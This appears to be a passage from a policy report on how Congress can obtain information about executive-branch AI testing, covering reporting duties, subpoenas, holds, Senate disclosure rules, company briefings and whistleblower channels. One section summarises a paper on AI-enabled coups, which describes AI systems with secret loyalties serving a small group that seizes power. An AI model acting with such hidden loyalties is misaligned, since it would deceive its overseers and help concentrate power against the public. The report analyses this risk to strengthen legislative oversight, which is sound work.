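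This duty covered all work on the subject, whatever the type of activity. An official couldn't avoid it by arguing that a test was network protection rather than intelligence, or that nobody had decided to use the result. Officials reported military and civilian work to the same committee, so its members could see how the two were connected. An equivalent for AI would cover the NSA's tests, the Pentagon's contracts and the Commerce Department's evaluations together. The committee could also send bills to both chambers, so its members could act on secrets they weren't allowed to explain to most of their colleagues.

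A reporting duty like the one for atomic energy would be harder to apply to AI. In 1946 the government owned the country's nuclear materials and weapons plants, and one commission ran them. Frontier models are built by private companies, and almost every agency uses AI. A duty to report "all matters" relating to AI would give a committee too many reports on routine tools such as spelling checkers and travel-booking software, so Congress would have to limit it to frontier models or to specific dangerous abilities.

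The joint committee's record is mixed as well. It became such a firm supporter of nuclear power that critics doubted it could oversee the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Its members had better access to information than most legislators do, but that did not make them skeptical. A joint committee on AI could easily become just as attached to the companies and agencies it dealt with every week. Sending the same report to two existing committees would be less efficient, but each could notice what the other missed.

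### The argument from AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a more alarming case for keeping legislatures informed. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others, any of whom might refuse. If AI could do their work, a small group might seize power with very few helpers. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to particular leaders, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning, hacking or weapons design.

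The paper recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, as Memorandum 11 already requires, and forbid official AI from serving partisan interests.

A skeptic could call this danger remote and a poor basis for a reporting law. Today's models can't replace an army, and a coup in the United States would face courts, state governments and a large public. Giving Congress access to powerful models would also create another place they could be stolen from.

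The argument about exclusive access is persuasive even if no one is planning a coup. When only officials know what a model can do, they have a large advantage over the legislators who are supposed to check them, even if they just want to win a budget fight or hide a mistake. A written reporting duty would reduce that advantage without placing a model in the Capitol. A drafter who took the argument seriously would require agencies to report who can give a model instructions, who can change its safeguards, and whether anyone outside that group can inspect its logs. The White House gap in section 705 would also matter much more to that drafter, because a President's own staff are an obvious example of a small group with unusual access.

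### Leaks, burden and unread reports

A report covering every new use of AI across 18 intelligence agencies would be an attractive target for foreign spies, who would now have to break into many separate systems to collect the same information. This is a stronger objection than the usual one that legislators leak secrets, because it applies even if no member does. The agencies could reduce the risk by sending operational details separately and letting members read them only in the committees' secure rooms. They could then disclose in the consolidated report that the NSA plans to use an agent to manage foreign access, without naming the countries or equipment involved.

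Writing these reports would also take time from people who could be testing models. The burden would be modest if agencies drew most of the text from inventories and test records they should have anyway, but it would grow quickly if every software update required notice. A committee could exempt routine office work and ordinary upgrades, and raise the threshold if the first report contained 400 entries. The expiry date in section 705 usefully forces Congress to decide whether the reports were worth the effort. But October 2032 is a long time away in this field, so the committees might review the definition every year when they write the authorization bill.

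Section 616 of S. 4615 would repeal a number of reporting and briefing requirements that the Senate Intelligence Committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. The same bill would add several new ones on AI, and agency officials might reasonably doubt whether anyone will read the resulting reports.

The committees could design the report to make that less likely. Each issue could begin with a short table of changes since the last one, listing uses started, uses abandoned, tests completed and tests overdue. A named staff member could have 30 days to send the agencies written questions, and could also receive the inspector general's sample. If that person has found nothing worth asking about after three reports, the committees should rewrite or repeal the requirement.

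## What Congress can do when information is withheld

An agency that is required to send Congress a report may send one that lacks detail, or none. Legislators can then apply pressure in the ways below, listed roughly from mildest to most drastic. A member acting alone can use only three of them: a letter, a hold and a speech.

| Step | Who must agree | How long it takes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
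| Letter | One member | Weeks, if officials answer | Officials ignore it at no cost |
| Hearing | The committee's chair | Weeks | Witnesses stay away or say little |
| Hold on a nominee | One senator | Weeks or months | The majority leader forces a vote |
| Condition on funds | Both chambers and the President | Most of a year | Negotiators drop it |
| Subpoena | The chair or a committee majority | Days to issue, years to enforce | The President claims executive privilege |
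| Contempt | A majority of the chamber | Weeks for the vote, years in court | The Justice Department won't prosecute |
| Vote to publish | The Senate Intelligence Committee, then the Senate if the President objects | About two to four weeks | Senators defer to the President |
| Speech in Congress | One member | Minutes | The chamber punishes the speaker |

### The letters about the testing framework

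A letter can achieve little, as the White House's unpublished framework for testing frontier models shows. On August 3, 2026, five Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to six officials, including the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce and the White House chief of staff. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the text published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). Three of the five sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee, including its vice chair, Mark Warner, whose office publicized the letter in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

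The senators asked nine questions, including what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict a model, which officials decide, whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can appeal. Their most pointed question was what law allowed officials to request changes to a model "formally or informally", and how officials recorded those requests. An honest answer to that question would show whether the NSA has been slowing models down, as VandeHei reported.

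But the senators didn't ask for a copy of the framework, a list of the models tested or any test results. They also didn't write to the director of the NSA, who decides which models are covered. A complete reply would have explained the rules but revealed almost nothing about what the models can do. The senators may have chosen questions that officials would find hard to refuse on security grounds. They also wanted to make a public case for legislation, and Gillibrand called current policy "a disaster" in her office's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

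In September, a coalition argued that sharing the framework with only the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Todd Young, a Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also pressed the White House for more oversight (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026). In October, two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted edits to the draft in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026).

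The deadline set in August passed in early September. On September 9, a White House official said only that the White House "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on implementing the framework, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). No public reply to either letter had appeared by early December, although officials may have answered privately.

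Such letters are easy to ignore because they have little legal force. In 2017 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the whole executive branch, concluded that individual members can't conduct oversight unless their chamber or committee has authorized them. In its view, even a ranking member has no special right to an answer. The duty under section 3092 to answer requests about intelligence activities applies only to requests from the intelligence committees.

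A 1928 law gives the minority a partial way around this. It requires executive agencies to give information to any five members of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, or any seven of the House Oversight Committee, who request it on matters within their committee's jurisdiction. Courts have not settled whether members can enforce the law. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that some of them could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after they dropped the case. The law would be easier to use against the Commerce Department than against the White House.

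### Hearings, nominees and money

At a hearing, committee members can ask officials follow-up questions, and the committee can put the officials under oath. But the chair decides whether to hold one. In June 2026 Senator Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had to ask its Republican chair to call the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to testify on AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later came off the witness list for the committee's December 3 hearing, according to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026).

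A senator can get more attention by placing a hold on a nominee, which means threatening to object to a quick vote. In late 2023 Senator Ron Wyden held up the nominee to lead the NSA to get the agency to acknowledge publicly that it bought Americans' internet data. Officials cleared the information for release within weeks, and the Senate confirmed the nominee. The hold would probably have failed if Wyden had demanded the NSA's whole benchmark instead of one specific fact that officials could disclose without much harm.

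The majority leader can always schedule a vote despite a hold, and holds have become weaker since 2025 because the Senate can now confirm lower-level nominees in groups. S. 4615 would also end Senate confirmation for several intelligence posts. In his minority views in the Senate Intelligence Committee's August report, Wyden objected most strongly to ending confirmation votes on the top lawyers at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. These lawyers advise on secret activities, so they are among the people a committee would most want to question about what their agencies must report.

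Congress has more power over money. Under 50 U.S.C. 3094, an agency can't spend funds on an intelligence activity that Congress has refused to fund. An activity generally counts as authorized only if the agency identified it in a budget request and Congress both authorized and appropriated the money. Congress could therefore forbid the NSA from using a new model in operations until the intelligence committees had received the test results. Such a condition would need the President's signature, but the President couldn't veto it without vetoing the rest of the bill.

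Section 3094 would be less useful for the testing framework, because much of that work may not be an intelligence activity and developers lend their models for free. Congress could instead withhold part of the National Cyber Director's office budget until the office delivered the document. That would be slow, since spending bills normally come once a year, but it would put pressure on people who have the document.

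### Subpoenas after the elections

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. If an official refuses, the House or Senate can vote to hold the official in contempt of Congress, a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail. But the Justice Department prosecutes contempt cases, and its position since 1984 has been that it won't do so when an official withholds information because the President has claimed executive privilege. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in June 2012. The department declined to prosecute him, and a lawsuit over the withheld documents ended in a settlement in 2019, after he had left office.

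The Senate is in a weaker position than the House to enforce its subpoenas in court. A federal statute lets the Senate sue to enforce them, but not against executive officials who refuse to comply on the government's behalf. The House can authorize a lawsuit against these officials, but its subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so an administration can often win by delaying.

Democrats will control both chambers, and therefore most subpoenas, from January 3, 2027. After the elections, the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee said "Lawyer up," according to ABC News' *Democrats take the House. Here's what they plan to investigate* (2026). But other issues are competing with the framework for their attention. The latest statements that Hendrix and Jackson had collected by November 24 were about Nvidia, its reinstated chief executive and export controls on chips.

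Senator Maria Cantwell may take more interest in the framework. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that she was in line to chair the Commerce Committee and had called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that hearings on the framework should be "on the top of the list" for the next Congress if this one won't hold them. The center is a liberal think tank, but Young's request suggests that at least some Republicans would cooperate.

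The elections don't make a subpoena easier to enforce against the administration. Of the six officials who received the August letter, White House chief of staff Susan Wiles would be the hardest to compel, because presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest advisers needn't testify at all. Lutnick and the other department heads depend on Congress for money and usually appear eventually.

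AI companies might be a better target for a subpoena. The White House reportedly stopped people from copying the final framework in August, but the companies that edited the July draft may still have that draft, along with their edits and emails. Congress could largely answer the October question about industry influence from those papers. The Senate can enforce a subpoena against a company in court, and a company has much less reason than a President to fight for years.

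### Egan and the control of secrets

When the information is classified, the executive has another argument for refusing, based on the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Court held that a federal personnel board could not review the Navy's reasons. It also said that the President's authority over national security information comes from his role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant."

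Executive branch lawyers conclude from this that Congress can't force the President to share a secret or let an employee share it without his permission. The Justice Department used *Egan* in 1998 to argue against a bill that would have let intelligence employees take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. The argument has some appeal, because a President who must protect a spy's life needs to control who learns the spy's name, and 535 legislators can't each decide that for themselves.

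Congress replies that the case concerned one man's clearance and a personnel board's powers under a statute, and did not raise the question of whether a President can withhold information from a committee. The opinion also makes an exception where "Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which suggests that Congress can legislate on the subject. It has often done so, as in 1946, when it decided which information about nuclear weapons was secret. The Constitution gives Congress the power to fund and regulate the armed forces, and it can't use that power sensibly without knowing what they do. Its 1998 whistleblower law includes a finding that Congress has its own "need to know" about wrongdoing in the executive branch.

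Congress has the better reading of *Egan*, but it wouldn't necessarily win every dispute, because the Supreme Court has never decided how far a President can go in withholding secrets from Congress. The closest precedent came from an appeals court. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with warrantless wiretaps. The company was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The court rejected claims to absolute control by both the House and the executive branch, and made them negotiate over what the subcommittee's staff could see. A dispute over the NSA's test results might well end in a similar bargain.

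The framework appears not to be classified, so *Egan* would provide little support for keeping it secret. The White House would probably claim privilege over its internal discussions instead. That claim would be hard to sustain because officials have already gone through the framework with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia.

### Publishing over the President's objection

Senate Resolution 400 gives the Senate a way to publish classified information even if the President objects. The procedure in section 8 has these steps:

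1. Any member of the Senate Intelligence Committee can request a vote on disclosure, and the committee must meet to vote within five days.
2. If the committee votes to disclose information that the executive wants kept secret, it consults the Senate's two party leaders and notifies the President.
3. The President has five days to object personally and in writing. He must certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.
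4. If he objects, the committee or the two leaders acting together can refer the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session.
5. The Senate then votes in public, normally within nine days of session, to approve the disclosure, reject it or send the decision back to the committee.

The Senate appears never to have overridden a President in this way. The procedure may still be useful as a threat, since it forces a President to sign his name to a refusal. The House has a similar rule, which its intelligence committee used in 2018 to release a Republican memo about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release within four days. When the committee voted to release the Democrats' reply, he objected at first, and a redacted version came out about two weeks later. The President wanted the first memo released, so its quick release is weak evidence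 that the rule works when a President objects.

A single member can also make classified information public without a vote. Under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber, so prosecutors can't charge them for it. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that the clause protected him and his aide for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private company to publish the papers.

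The clause doesn't protect members from discipline by their own chamber. The Senate can expel a member by a two-thirds vote, and its ethics committee must investigate unauthorized disclosures of intelligence. Agencies might also tell the member's committee less in future. Reading out the location of an unrepaired flaw would be reckless. The case for disclosing that the NSA had secretly blocked three commercial models would be much stronger, but a senator would still have to judge correctly what was safe to reveal, probably without expert advice. A senator who obtained the framework could read it into the record at far less risk, provided none of it turned out to be classified.

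### Wyden's amendments to the classified annex

Most of these steps depend on a majority, which can also use its votes to stop an inquiry. The Senate Intelligence Committee's majority did so in May 2026, when it refused to consider Wyden's two amendments to the classified annex of S. 4615. The chair, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had not filed them "in compliance with Committee deadlines". Wyden appealed, and Cotton moved to table the appeal, which disposes of it without a direct vote on the ruling. The motion passed 9 to 8, with every Republican voting for it.

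Wyden wrote in the Senate Intelligence Committee's report that he couldn't recall the committee ever refusing to consider an annex amendment, "regardless of when it was submitted", and that the majority had denied him even a discussion of the activities. He did not argue that he had met the deadline. In a separate joint statement, he and Senator Martin Heinrich wrote that the process had "denied necessary debate". Both were also concerned about the activities and the annex's support for them, and both voted against the bill. Five of the eight senators who had opposed Cotton's motion later voted for the bill.

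The report doesn't say that the activities involved AI, or what the deadline was. Committees need deadlines, especially for secret text that members must read in a secure room. But if timing was the only problem, Cotton could have let Wyden explain his concerns and then defeated the amendments with the same nine votes. Because Cotton refused any discussion, members voted on the annex without hearing the objections of a colleague who had studied it.

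Wyden could still have asked the committee for a vote on public disclosure, but he would probably have lost that too. When Democrats take over the committee in January, they can treat Republican amendments the same way. Both parties therefore have a reason to adopt a rule that guarantees every member a few minutes to explain an annex amendment, even a late one.

### What companies can tell a committee

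A committee that can't get an answer from an agency can ask the developer. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee classified briefings on their new cyber models and the risks to critical infrastructure. The briefings also touched on a White House memo about Chinese efforts to copy American models. OpenAI told Axios that its briefing was one of several it gave House and Senate committees that week, and Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff. In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Warner was due to meet its chief executive, Sam Altman, but his spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

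A company can usually share the results of its own tests. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's results don't become secret just because the NSA found the same thing. But company employees who learned the NSA's findings through a security clearance have signed a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, and the executive branch would insist on deciding which legislators they could tell. The standard agreement states, however, that it doesn't override the laws on reporting wrongdoing to Congress.

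Order 14409 adds conditions on confidentiality and nondisclosure. The developer can presumably waive those that protect its trade secrets. Others might bar it from revealing what officials asked it to change in a model, which is what the senators wanted to know in August. An ordinary confidentiality agreement is generally no defense against a congressional subpoena, so a company that wants to cooperate sometimes asks to be subpoenaed. This "friendly subpoena" lets it share unclassified material without breaching the agreement. If the material were classified, the Justice Department could sue to stop the company, as it did with AT&T.

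Companies have their own reasons to be selective about what they tell Congress. They sell to the agencies involved, and after the June order that made Anthropic suspend access to its models, none of them can be sure that being candid won't hurt them. A developer might also exaggerate what its model can do to attract customers, or play down an accident to avoid regulation. A committee could ask the company and the agency the same questions separately. If the NSA reported that a model had failed a test that the developer said it had passed, the committee could ask both to explain the discrepancy.

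### Whistleblowers

Suppose an NSA engineer knows that a briefing left out an alarming test result. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and later amendments, the engineer can take the complaint to an inspector general as an "urgent concern". The term covers serious abuses and violations of law in intelligence activities, as well as lying to Congress or willfully withholding an important fact from it. It doesn't cover disagreements about policy, such as whether the NSA should use the model.

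The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and send it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence. That official then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes on an inaccurate version, the engineer can contact the committees directly, but must first notify the director and follow the director's instructions for contacting them securely.

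In 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence did not forward it to the committees within seven days, because the Justice Department advised that it wasn't an urgent concern under the law. They received it after a public dispute, about a month after the inspector general's decision, and might have waited much longer if the inspector general had not told them it existed.

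A director can also delay a complaint by withholding the security instructions. Section 306 of S. 4615 would prevent this by requiring the inspectors general to provide the instructions within seven calendar days after learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. Wyden welcomed the change but pointed out that the directors would still see the details of complaints, which could expose whistleblowers to retaliation. A complaint about the President's AI task force could go to Jay Clayton, who leads it.

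According to Wyden, the bill leaves out other whistleblower protections that had been in the committee's earlier bills, some for the last five years. His amendment to restore them failed 8 to 9 on a party-line vote. The committee's report doesn't list the omitted protections. Existing law already forbids reprisals, but intelligence employees generally can't sue over them and must rely on reviews within the executive branch. Section 608 might help indirectly, because it would require an agency to tell the committees when it referred a current or former intelligence employee for prosecution. A committee could then notice if the person was one of its sources.

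These channels were designed for intelligence agencies and their contractors. An employee of a developer that voluntarily lends the NSA a model may not count as a contractor, and so might not be protected. A Commerce Department employee with a copy of the testing framework would have an easier route, since the ordinary whistleblower law protects federal employees who give Congress unclassified evidence of wrongdoing. But keeping a document secret isn't wrongdoing in itself, so the employee would need to reasonably believe that the document showed wrongdoing, such as officials breaking the law to favor one company over its rivals.
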